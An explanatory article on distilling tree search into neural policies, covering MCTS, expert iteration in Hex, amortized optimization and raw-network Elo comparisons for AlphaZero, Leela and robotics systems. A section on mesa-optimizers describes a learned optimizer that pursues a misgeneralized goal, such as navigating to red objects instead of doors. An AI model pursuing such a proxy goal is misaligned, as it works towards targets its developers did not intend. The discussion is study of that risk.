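# Distilling search into a neural policy, and how far that replaces search inside the network

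## Search, imitation of search, and the question between them

Distilling search into a neural policy means training a neural network to reproduce the decisions of a program that looks ahead. The program may examine thousands of possible futures before choosing a move, while the network gives its answer in one pass. The best-known example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its network improves by imitating a search and then guides the next search, in a repeating cycle that researchers call expert iteration.

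Such networks often play well even with the search program switched off, but it is much less clear how. They may have memorized a very large number of good answers during training, or they may have learned to look ahead internally to some extent. The difference affects how far imitation can replace search, and it is also relevant to a worry in AI safety about networks that pursue goals of their own.

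### The three parts of a search

A search chooses an action at the moment of decision by generating candidates and comparing their predicted results. It has three parts: a world model that predicts the position an action leads to, an evaluator that scores that position, and a selection loop that compares the scored candidates and repeats until it has chosen one.

In an example small enough to work by hand, a player can capture a piece or retreat, and the opponent can answer each move with a quiet move or a counterattack. The evaluator scores each final position by the player's chance of winning.

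| Player's move | Opponent's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Quiet reply | 0.9 |
| Capture | Counterattack | 0.3 |
| Retreat | Quiet reply | 0.6 |
| Retreat | Counterattack | 0.5 |

A competent opponent picks the reply that is worst for the player. The capture is therefore worth 0.3 and the retreat 0.5, so the player should retreat. Game theorists call this calculation minimax. Averaging the replies would favour the capture, by 0.6 to 0.55.

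The world model supplied the four final positions and the evaluator supplied the four numbers. Without the selection loop, the system would have a table of positions and numbers but no decision, so search requires a selection loop as well as a world model and an evaluator. A network can also have a world model without relying on it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) discusses a network trained on the board game Othello that has an internal model of the board but still makes its predictions using a variety of brittle rules of thumb.

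Look-ahead requires less than search. A player who follows the capture as far as the counterattack and scores the resulting position at 0.3 has looked ahead. To search, the player must also score the retreat and compare the two moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

### Policies, value networks and Monte Carlo tree search

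The game trees of chess and Go are too large to search in full, so a program has to choose which branches to explore and where to stop. Two learned functions help with this. A policy gives a probability for each possible action in a situation, and a value network estimates how good the situation is. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which uses one network for both: (p, v) = f(s), where s is the position, p the list of move probabilities and v the expected result of the game.

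Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses these two outputs to grow a tree of future positions, one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. It adds that position and runs the network on it, then carries the value v back up the path, updating an average and a visit count for each move. Because the two players have opposite goals, the program multiplies the value by −1 at each turn, as *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) describes.

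On the way down, the simulation always takes the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average result of the simulations that have taken move a from position s. P(s,a) is the policy's probability for that move. N(s,a) counts how often simulations have tried the move, and N(s) is the total count for all moves from s. The rule adds a bonus to the average result so far. The bonus is large for moves that the policy favours. It shrinks each time the search tries the move and grows slowly while the search tries other moves. The number c sets the weight of the bonus relative to the average.

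Suppose that in the example above the policy gives the capture 0.7 and the retreat 0.3, c is 1.25, and positions further down score like those in the table. After eight simulations, the capture might have five visits and an average of 0.48, and the retreat three visits and an average of 0.55. The rule gives the capture 0.48 + 0.41 = 0.89 and the retreat 0.55 + 0.27 = 0.82, so the ninth simulation tries the capture. It reaches the counterattack, and the capture's average drops to 0.45. The retreat now leads by 0.831 to 0.825. The lead switches several more times, but over hundreds of simulations the capture's average falls towards 0.3 and most of the visits go to the retreat.

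A search algorithm that averages evaluations ends up close to the minimax answer because its visits concentrate on the opponent's best replies. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) note in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that it converges to the minimax value in two-player zero-sum games. Silver and colleagues point out that averaging also helps when the evaluator is a neural network, because the network's errors tend to cancel, while strict minimax carries the largest error up to the root.

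After the simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits or draws a move in proportion to the visits. The network also learns to imitate each move's share of the visits. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move of its training games, and a distilled policy has to approximate the same answer in a single pass.

In AlphaZero, programmers wrote the world model (the rules of the game) and the selection loop, while training produced the policy and the evaluator. Its successor MuZero, built by Schrittwieser and colleagues, also learns its world model, but the selection loop is still ordinary code outside the network. Whether a distilled network searches depends largely on whether training has produced another such loop inside it.

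### Direct and amortized optimization

Search belongs to a wider family of methods under the name of direct optimization, in which a system solves for the best answer to the input in front of it. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, sets the problem up in a general form. With x for the input, y for a possible answer and J for the cost of giving that answer to that input, the task is to find

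best(x) = the y that minimizes J(y; x)

For a game, x is the position, y is a move, and J is the negative of the move's value. Direct optimization searches from scratch for the y that minimizes J for every x.

Amortized optimization pays for the work in advance. It collects solutions to many past inputs and fits a function f with adjustable parameters θ, so that f(x; θ) comes close to best(x). The training objective in Amos's simplest version is to find

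the θ that minimizes the average over x of ‖best(x) − f(x; θ)‖²

that is, the mean squared distance between the known solution and the function's guess. When the answer is a set of move probabilities, another measure of mismatch replaces the squared distance. AlphaZero minimizes −Σ π(a) · log p(a), summed over the moves a, where π(a) is a move's share of the search's visits and p(a) is the network's probability for it.

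The word "amortize" comes from accounting, where it means to spread out a cost. Amortization can make solving problems much faster. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network answers a batch of 1,024 optimization problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

Fitting past solutions works best, according to Amos, when the solutions are predictable and the range of inputs is not too wide. It can fail when one input has several right answers. The training objective also measures distance from the solution without accounting for the consequences of an error. If the search gave no visits to either of two moves, AlphaZero's objective penalizes a network equally for putting five per cent of its probability on either one, though one may be harmless and the other may lose the game.

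Amos calls a model "fully amortized" if it has no access to J after training. A distilled policy fits that description, since it is given no simulator or scoring function when it plays. But the definition covers only what the model receives from outside, so it doesn't settle whether f has learned to match the search's answers by computing something like J internally and using it to compare moves.

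### Mesa-optimizers

AI safety researchers call that possibility mesa-optimization. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) count a system as an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A trained model that meets this condition is a mesa-optimizer, and the training process that produced it is the base optimizer. Each has its own objective.

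By this definition, a system can get good results without being an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but runs no search. The cap's designer did the optimizing. Similarly, a distilled policy, however complex, might run no search itself because all the searching was done before it played a game.

The distinction matters most in situations unlike those of training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a maze-running program that is rewarded for reaching doors, all of which are red in training. If it has learned to plan routes towards red things, it will do perfectly in training. But in a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, it may navigate skilfully to the red objects instead. A system that only imitates past solutions can also go wrong in new surroundings, but there is less reason to expect it to work out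 new and effective ways of reaching the wrong target. How much safer this makes it is disputed, and Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for the coherent, unsafe goals that worry them.

They also guessed that a plain network that learned to play chess well by trial and error would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally, and so become a mesa-optimizer. Distilled networks are a good way to test that guess, because they learn from a search and may be able to copy its answers without copying its method.

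### Three hypotheses about a distilled network

Under the first hypothesis, the network only matches patterns. It associates features of the current position, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, with moves that tended to be good in training. In the small game above, it would retreat because retreating is usually good in similar positions, without computing any future positions.

The second hypothesis is that the network looks ahead along single lines. It selects a promising continuation, computes some of its consequences and uses the result in choosing a move. For example, it might follow the retreat to the counterattack, arrive at 0.5 and choose the retreat because that value is high enough, without computing what the capture leads to.

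The third is full search, in which the network represents both moves and their consequences, scores them, and has some mechanism for selecting the move with the better score.

A network that copied its teacher perfectly would behave the same under all three hypotheses. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that emulates a planner almost perfectly, and they judge by behaviour instead of mechanism. They look for easy generalization to new situations, learning from little data and better results with more thinking time. Real networks copy imperfectly, and the hypotheses predict different errors and different internal workings.

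| | Pattern-matched answers | Look-ahead along single lines | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep problems | Solves those that resemble training positions; fails on long, unusual combinations | Solves long lines if the first idea is right; fails if it must drop that idea for another | Solves both kinds, up to a depth set by the network's size |
| Unfamiliar positions | Steep loss of strength | Calculation carries over; the choice of which line to follow may not | Smallest loss, if the world model and evaluator still work |
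| Extra thinking time | No gain | Gain until the line is worked out | Gain continues as the network compares more lines |
| Internal representations | Present features; any trace of future moves has no effect on the choice | Future moves from one line, with an effect on the choice | Rival lines with scores, and a mechanism that selects among them |

None of these tests is conclusive. A network with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of computation for every position, so there is no direct way to test it with more time. That test works on recurrent networks, which can repeat the same layers for extra steps before they act. Failure in unfamiliar positions doesn't rule out search, because a search with a bad evaluator will also pick bad moves.

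Looking inside the network is more direct. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a future move from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Jenner and colleagues therefore also use activation patching. They run the network on a position, replace part of its internal activity with the corresponding part from a slightly altered position, and measure how much the probability of the chosen move falls. If the replaced part belongs to the square of a future move and the effect is large, the network was relying on information stored there.

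Search differs from single-line look-ahead in requiring at least two lines and a choice between them. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, disrupts the squares that matter to one line of play and checks whether the network switches to the alternative. Search would produce such a switch, but a network with two pattern-matched candidates would also fall back on one when the other lost support. The selection mechanism itself would be better evidence. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes something like this in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where two possible paths compete and the winner suppresses the other.

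One network may also fit more than one of the hypotheses. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network in which learned preferences can override look-ahead, so which hypothesis fits best may change from one position to the next.

### Measuring strength with Elo ratings

Studies of game-playing programs usually report strength as an Elo rating, which players gain by winning and lose by losing. If players A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), the expected score of A against B is

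E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, a lead of 400 about 0.91 and a lead of 800 about 0.99. (Silver and colleagues print the formula with the constant e in place of 10, which taken literally would turn a 200-point lead into 0.62. The usual scale uses powers of ten.)

Only differences in rating are meaningful, and only among players who have met each other or share opponents. A rating of 2600 among the human users of a chess website can't be compared with a rating of 2600 in a tournament of chess engines. Rating gaps are also hard to compare across games. Silver and colleagues observe that frequent draws between strong chess players compress the scale relative to shogi or Go, so the same advantage in skill produces a smaller gap.

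## Expert iteration in the game of Hex

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration and tested it on the board game Hex. DeepMind independently developed the same method for its Go program AlphaGo Zero, using roughly 100,000 times as much computation. The Hex experiments are small, but they include a match between a network and the search it had copied, which is the most direct way to measure how much of a search a network can learn.

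In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the north and south edges with a chain of stones, and White tries to connect the west and east edges. One player's finished chain blocks the other player, so there are no draws. Anthony and colleagues used a 9×9 board, which has 81 possible opening moves.

### The cycle

The 2017 paper calls the search the expert and the network the apprentice. One round of expert iteration has four steps:

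1. The current network plays games against itself, and the program picks positions from those games.
2. The program runs a tree search from each position and records which moves the search prefers.
3. A new network learns to predict those preferences from the position alone.
4. The new network takes over the job of guiding the search, and the next round begins.

The search finds strong continuations for one position at a time. The network generalizes from them to positions that no search has examined, and it is fast enough for the next search to use throughout the tree. The new network can at best match the search it imitates, so the gain from a round depends on how much stronger that search is than the network that guided it, and on how closely the new network imitates the search.

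The first search had no network to guide it. It was a Monte Carlo tree search with 10,000 simulations per move, and it judged each new position by finishing the game with random moves and noting the winner. Once a trained network was available, the program added a bonus to each move's score:

100 · p(a) / (n(a) + 1)

Here p(a) is the network's probability for move a, and n(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it. The bonus shrinks as visits accumulate, like the one in AlphaZero's search. For a move with a probability of 0.5, it starts at 50, far more than any average result, and drops to about 0.5 after 100 visits and to 0.01 after 5,000.

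### Chosen moves and visit shares

Anthony and colleagues compared two targets for training the network to imitate the search. The first is the move the search chose, a*, and the network is trained to minimize −log p(a*). The second is each move's share of the visits at the root, n(s,a)/n(s), where s is the position the search started from. Training on visit shares uses the cross-entropy loss, −Σ n(s,a)/n(s) · log p(a), as AlphaZero does.

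Suppose three moves have visit shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the network gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is

−(0.6 · log 0.4 + 0.3 · log 0.4 + 0.1 · log 0.2) = 0.986

Even a perfect copy would score 0.898, because the shares are spread over several moves. The network's loss is 0.088 higher than this, and that difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Training can reduce only that part of the loss. If the network learned from the chosen move alone, its loss would be −log 0.4 = 0.916, and training would keep pushing the first move's probability towards 1 and the other two towards 0.

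Visit shares also indicate how much a mistake matters. Suppose the search splits its visits between two moves 0.51 to 0.49 in one position and 0.95 to 0.05 in another. A network that gives the better move a probability of only 0.3 in both positions has the same chosen-move loss in each, 1.204. Its divergence from the visit shares is 0.096 in the first position and 0.963 in the second, so training on visit shares mostly corrects errors in positions where the search had a clear preference.

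On a first dataset of 100,000 positions, the two targets led to almost the same accuracy. The network's top move differed from the search's in 47.0% of positions when it was trained on chosen moves and in 47.7% when it was trained on visit shares. Yet the visit-share network was 50 ± 13 Elo stronger, which corresponds to an expected score of about 57%. It made slightly more mistakes, but they were apparently less serious. Visit shares also suit expert iteration because the next search uses the network's probabilities for every move, including those the last search rejected.

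The visit shares are the only part of the search in the training data. A search of 10,000 simulations builds a tree with thousands of positions, including replies that refute tempting moves, but the visit shares are a list of at most 81 numbers, well under a kilobyte. The training objective doesn't require the network to reproduce the tree's intermediate steps, so if a network trained this way does look ahead, it has learned its own method of doing so. Other projects keep more of the search. For example, in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) turn some of the continuations into text for training language models.

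### Learning from the positions the network reaches

A network can imitate its teacher well on the teacher's positions and still play badly in its own games. Its first error may lead to a position the teacher would never have reached. The network has had little training on such positions, so another error becomes more likely.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how badly errors can compound. Suppose a learner errs with probability ε per step on positions from the expert's own play, and a task lasts T steps. In the worst case, one error leads to mistakes at every later step, and the expected number of mistakes can grow as fast as T²ε. With an error rate of 1% and 30 steps, that bound is 9 mistakes, compared with an expected 0.3 if errors didn't compound.

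Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The expert plays first, and the learner trains on its moves. Then the learner plays, and the expert supplies the move it would have made in each position the learner reached. The learner trains on all the data collected so far, and the process repeats. If the learner errs with probability ε on positions from its own play, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can repair a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If the expert cannot repair mistakes, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

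Anthony and colleagues drew their first 100,000 positions from games between weaker searches that ran 1,000 simulations per move. They used one position per game because positions from the same game are too similar. They then added three batches of 100,000 positions from the network's own games, labeled by the full search. The network gained 120 Elo. Some of that gain must come from having four times as much data, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of using positions from the network's own games.

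Expert iteration already includes this remedy, because each round starts with positions from the network's own games. Unlike in DAgger, the expert also improves.

### The network against its teacher

After the extra batches, the network won 87 of its 162 games against the 10,000-simulation search it had learned from. The difference from an even score could be due to chance. Other researchers had earlier trained a network to copy tree search on Atari games, but it performed much worse than the search, even with 800,000 moves to learn from.

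The network matched the search in strength but seems to have often preferred different moves, judging by the 47.7% disagreement measured before the extra batches. Some of these differences would have been between moves of nearly equal value. The search was also a fairly crude teacher because it judged positions by random play, and its visit shares were very noisy. A network trained on hundreds of thousands of these searches can average out some of the noise, which makes it less surprising that one pass through the network could match 10,000 simulations.

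Anthony and colleagues then used the network to guide a search, which won 97% of its games against the unguided search, a lead of about 600 Elo points. The network made the search about half as fast, but this offset little of the gain. Doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search let it beat the original version only 56% of the time, a lead of about 40 points. So although the network alone had matched the unguided search it learned from, adding search to the network still produced a much stronger player.

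The next round's network is trained to imitate the guided search, and repeating this cycle kept producing improvements. In a longer training run, later networks playing without search comfortably beat earlier guided searches. Adding a value network strengthened both the search and the networks trained to imitate it.

The same paper compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a trial-and-error method that makes moves more likely if they occurred in games the network won. Both methods started from the same imitation-trained network. Over five training runs, expert iteration improved steadily and reached stronger play with fewer network evaluations. Anthony and colleagues attribute this steadiness to the search, which considers several replies to each move, so the network is less likely to learn tricks that work only against its current opponent. Expert iteration did better still when it kept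 data from earlier rounds and updated the network more often.

Their final program also played MoHex 1.0, from a family of programs that had won every Computer Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. MoHex relies on hand-written Hex knowledge, including a theorem prover that discards provably inferior moves. The new program, which started with only the rules, won 75.3% of games when both sides ran 10,000 simulations, and 59.3% when MoHex ran 100,000. It won 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds per move and its endgame solver switched on. These results measure the network and search together, not the raw network. A newer version, MoHex 2.0, was already about 250 Elo stronger than MoHex 1.0 on an 11×11 board.

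### Why search improves a policy

Expert iteration only works if the search's answer is better than the policy that guided it. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, define a policy improvement operator as a procedure that takes any suboptimal policy and returns one that does at least as well from every state, and better from at least one. Such an operator usually moves probability towards actions with higher estimated values. If the estimates are the exact values of the old policy, this guarantees an improvement.

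The visit shares of an AlphaZero-style search approximate a step of this kind. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, show that they approach the solution of

the y that maximizes Σ q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(p, y)

where y is a set of move probabilities, q(a) is the search's average result for move a, and p is the network's policy. The first term rewards probability on moves that did well in the search. The second is a penalty for moving away from the network's policy, with KL(p, y) = Σ p(a) · log(p(a)/y(a)). The weight of the penalty is

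λ = c · √N / (|A| + N)

where N is the number of simulations, |A| the number of possible moves, and c the exploration constant in the search rule. In a long search λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the network's opinion matters less and the search results matter more. The solution has the form y(a) = λ · p(a) / (α − q(a)), with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The reason lies in the search rule, which sends each simulation to the move with the highest score. Each visit lowers that move's bonus, so the scores even out over time. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that the solution y is essentially the policy that makes all the scores equal. Grill and colleagues prove that every simulation goes to a move whose share of the visits is no higher than its share in y, which keeps pulling the visit shares towards y.

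The earlier choice between a capture and a retreat shows the size of the effect. The network gives the capture 0.7 and the retreat 0.3, although their true values are 0.3 and 0.5, and c is 1.25. If the search already has the right values for q, the formula gives the following probabilities:

| Simulations | λ | Capture | Retreat | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (network's policy) | – | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
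| 8 | 0.354 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 800 | 0.044 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

The new policy's expected value under q is never lower than that of the network's own policy. The penalty is zero when the policy is unchanged, so the formula gives a different policy only if the gain in expected value is at least as large as the penalty.

The weak point is that improvement is judged by q, which the search estimates with a network that makes errors. Oren and colleagues note that real improvement is guaranteed only when the values are exact. If the value network badly misjudges a type of position, the search can shift probability towards the wrong move, and the next network will learn the mistake.

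Visit counts are whole numbers, which is another problem for small searches. Grill and colleagues show that, under the simplifying assumption that the solution stays fixed during the search, a move's visit share differs from its probability in the solution by at most (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N). For 81 moves and 10,000 simulations, this limit is 0.008. For the 18 actions of an Atari game and 5 simulations, it is 0.74, which is too loose to guarantee much. They tested this on Ms. Pac-Man with a scaled-down version of MuZero. Training the network on the exact solution instead of the visit shares made a large difference at 5 simulations per move but no noticeable difference at 50. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* adds that AlphaZero can fail to improve its network if the search doesn't try every move at the root, and proposes a different way of sampling moves to prevent this.

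### Better teachers and stronger networks

The search that improves the policy doesn't have to use a tree. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) replaced the tree with a copy of the network's policy. The program simulates lines of play from the current position, scores the last position of each with the value network, and adjusts the copy's final layers so that successful moves become more likely in later simulations. This is a small amount of reinforcement learning for a single game, and the program discards the adjusted copy afterwards.

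They compared this method with tree search and with plain Monte Carlo search, which estimates the value of each first move but doesn't improve its later moves during the search. All three used 800 simulations per move. The table gives their Elo leads over the raw network on a 9×9 board at three stages of one training run, with error margins of about 30 points.

| Stage of training | Plain Monte Carlo search | Policy gradient search | Tree search |
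|---|---|---|---|
| Early (epoch 10 of 450) | 335 | 466 | 481 |
| Halfway (epoch 230) | 153 | 198 | 244 |
| End (epoch 450) | 125 | 166 | 171 |

The searches ranked in the same order when used to train networks. Networks that learned from tree search were strongest, even when they played without search, followed by networks that learned from policy gradient search. Plain Monte Carlo search in effect improves the policy by one step, while the other two also improve later moves, and this difference accumulated over many rounds. The agent trained with policy gradient search beat MoHex 2.0 by 375 games to 273, while the one trained with plain Monte Carlo search lost to it by 540 to 108.

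In the table, the benefit of search also shrinks as the network improves, from 481 points to 171. This drop may partly reflect the test conditions. The matches began from every possible first move, and many of those give one side a large advantage, so strong players often split the games regardless of which is better. A 9×9 board also leaves limited room for improvement. For fully trained AlphaZero-type networks, tree search was worth 123 points on 9×9 but 269 on 13×13.

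In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured more systematically how far training can replace search, using about 200 AlphaZero models trained on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On the largest board, models trained with ten times as much computation needed about fifteen times less search to play at the same strength. This trade-off held down to a search of a single node, which is close to the network playing alone. Jones had expected search to need much less computation than training, and explains the result by noting that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all of them.

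This is strong evidence that amortization can replace search in Hex, at least on small boards. Jones's best agents matched perfect play on a 9×9 board, though they still used a 64-node search. But the minimum computation for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. If that trend continued, a 13×13 board would need about 2,400 times as much computation as a 9×9 one.

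### Robots that learn from search

Two robotics groups used the same cycle in late 2026. Search in robotics needs a physics simulator, which a robot may not have when it acts. This is a practical reason to distill search into a network.

In *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions*, Saha, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to pack shelves, where an early placement can use up space that a later object needs. Their policy first learned from demonstrations of moving single objects only. A tree search in simulation then found longer plans, and the policy and a value function learned from the search trees over several rounds. On 15 new shelf-packing tasks, the system succeeded 80.0% of the time without a simulator. On a real robot, it completed two of three shelf-packing trials and one of three table-clearing trials, while the starting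 policy failed all six.

But the system still does part of a search when it chooses an action. The policy proposes several actions, the value function scores them, and the robot carries out the best one. The system doesn't predict the states that the actions lead to, as a full search would. The policy alone improved from 13.3% to 46.7% over the rounds of training, well short of 80.0%, partly because Saha and colleagues trained it on every feasible action in the tree, good or bad, and left the ranking to the value function.

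*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies expert iteration to a simulated robot that unloads boxes from a truck. It replaces tree search with a simpler method that samples ten candidate plans and keeps the one that does best in simulation. When the training data paired each observation with a single action, as when a Hex network is trained only on chosen moves, the policy tended to propose nearly the same grasp every time, so the search had little to choose from. Recording ten possible actions per observation, in a dataset of the same total size, made both the search and later rounds of expert iteration much more effective, although collecting the data took about 30 times as much computation. The success rate still fell slightly in the later rounds. Chew Chia and colleagues attribute this to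 imperfect copying and a gradual loss of variety, since only the first policy had learned from several actions per observation.

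## AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero with the search switched off

Anthony and colleagues' first Hex network matched the search it was trained to copy, but that search was weak because it judged positions by random play. In DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero, a strong network guides the search and keeps learning from the search's results over millions of games. To measure how much of the search the network has learned, researchers switch the search off and let the raw network choose every move. In Go and chess, the raw network plays well but loses almost every game to the full program. In most of the video games and control tasks tested, it scores nearly as well as the full program.

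### AlphaGo Zero

The best-known measurement comes from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (October 2017), in which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero for about 40 days on 29 million games against itself. They then entered it in a tournament against earlier versions of AlphaGo, with five seconds per move. The raw network competed as a separate player that always chose its most probable move.

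| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol in March 2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | 3,055 |

The raw network, using a single pass per move, was only 89 Elo points below AlphaGo Fan, which gives it an expected score of about 37%. AlphaGo Fan was the first program to beat a professional player, and it searched with 176 graphics processors. Against the full AlphaGo Zero, which was 2,130 points stronger than the raw network, the Elo formula gives an expected score of about five in a million. That figure is too small to check by playing games and depends on a chain of results against players in between, so it means little more than that the raw network would practically never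 win.

The 2,130-point gap also overstates how badly the network copied the search it was trained on. In an earlier three-day training run, each search used 1,600 simulations and took about 0.4 seconds. If the searches in the 40-day run were similar, the full program had more than ten times as long to search each move in the tournament as in training.

A ladder is a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board. Ladders are among the first things human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero came to understand them only late in training, which surprised Silver and colleagues. Each move in a ladder is simple, but the outcome can depend on a stone at the far side of the board, so a player who cannot follow the sequence to its end has to recognize the result from the whole position. AlphaGo Zero's late grasp of ladders suggests that this kind of recognition is hard for a network to absorb.

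### AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero in one tournament

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) made the most useful older comparison for chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They mainly studied transformers they had trained to copy the chess engine Stockfish, but they also tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero with and without search. Leela is an open-source program that reproduces AlphaZero's method on volunteers' computers. Each pair of players in the tournament played 400 games from a variety of standard openings.

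| Program | Policy only | Value network only | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The margins of error are 16 to 25 points. AlphaZero's policy was 693 points weaker than its 400-simulation search, so its expected score against the search is about 2%. Leela's policy was 566 points weaker than its search, for an expected score of about 4%. The policies also solved fewer chess puzzles, which count as solved only if the player finds the whole sequence of moves. Of 10,000 puzzles, AlphaZero's policy solved 56.1% and its search 95.6%, while Leela's policy solved 88.6% and its search 99.6%.

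The players in the middle column do some search, despite the label. A value network only scores positions, so to choose a move, a program has to try each legal move (roughly 30 in an average chess position), score the resulting position and compare the scores. This is a complete search one move deep, and it gained AlphaZero 215 points and Leela 126.

Leela's value network also came within 52 Elo points of AlphaZero's 400-simulation search, an expected score of about 43%. A better network with about 30 evaluations per move therefore played almost as well as an older one with 400, although Leela's raw policy was still well behind.

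These gaps apply only within the tournament. Against other bots on the chess website Lichess, Leela's policy reached 2224 and its search 2620. That gap is 396 points instead of 566, so the policy's expected score against the search would be about 9% instead of 4%. Full-strength engines are rated on a third scale. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela from the Computer Chess Rating Lists in April 2026. Subtracting the policy's tournament rating of 2292 from 3444 would give a gap of 1,152 points that no experiment has measured.

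### Better networks and better searches

Improving the raw network closes its gap with search only slowly, because search also benefits from a better network. In the tournament, Leela's policy was 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's, but Leela with search was also 388 points stronger than AlphaZero with search, so the gap shrank by only 127 points.

Leela's later change of architecture had a similar effect. The networks in the table are convolutional, so they combine information from neighbouring squares layer by layer. Leela's developers have since moved to transformers, which can combine information from any squares directly. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that the raw policy of the transformer BT4 was 270 points stronger than that of the team's best convolutional network, with fewer parameters and less computation. Wizwand's *Chess Playing Strength on Chess Tournament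 200 games per pair (test)* (2026), a page that collects benchmark results, lists 2374 for the policy of a Leela transformer and 2096 for that of a convolutional Leela network, a similar gap of 278 points.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the transformer also added over 100 rating points to Leela with search and led to tournament victories over Stockfish. The raw network gained more than twice as much, so the gap between it and the full engine probably narrowed again. The size of the change is uncertain because frequent draws between top engines compress their ratings.

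In a more controlled comparison for AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues trained four networks of different designs on the same games and gave each the same search. Using a residual network, a newer design, raised the full program's strength by over 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more, even though the combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves. Part of the second gain came from faster computation, but the combined network also evaluated positions more accurately, and the search uses those evaluations throughout its tree.

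*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (September 2026), a small project, shows that the gap between playing with and without search can still be very large. Its large network, trained on a limited budget, is rated 1,658 with its policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The search adds 1,593 points and takes under five seconds on a consumer graphics card. The benefit diminishes as search increases, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 points. The project also trained a much smaller network to copy the large one, but ten times as much search did not make up for its weaker play. The small network reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches, while the large one reached about 3,114 with 10,000.

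All of this follows from expert iteration, in which each improvement in the network also improves the search at every position in its tree. The raw network can catch up only when the search has little to add. That happens when the network already plays almost perfectly, as on a small Hex board, and it can happen when errors in the evaluator or the world model prevent the search from finding better moves.

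Imitation may be another cause. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out two mismatches between copying a search and playing without one. First, visit shares are only a noisy guide to the best move for a player who won't search on later moves either. Second, the training positions come from games played with search, and the raw network reaches different ones, a problem DAgger addresses.

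Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct both mismatches in a Leela transformer. The network played against itself without search, and training rewarded moves that led to better results. A penalty kept it from abandoning moves that the original network had rated highly. After about two thousand training steps, accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on 100,000 puzzles and from 77% to 81% on puzzles with a forced mate in four moves. Playing strength stayed about the same or improved slightly. The run was short, but its results don't suggest that the mismatches explain a gap of several hundred points.

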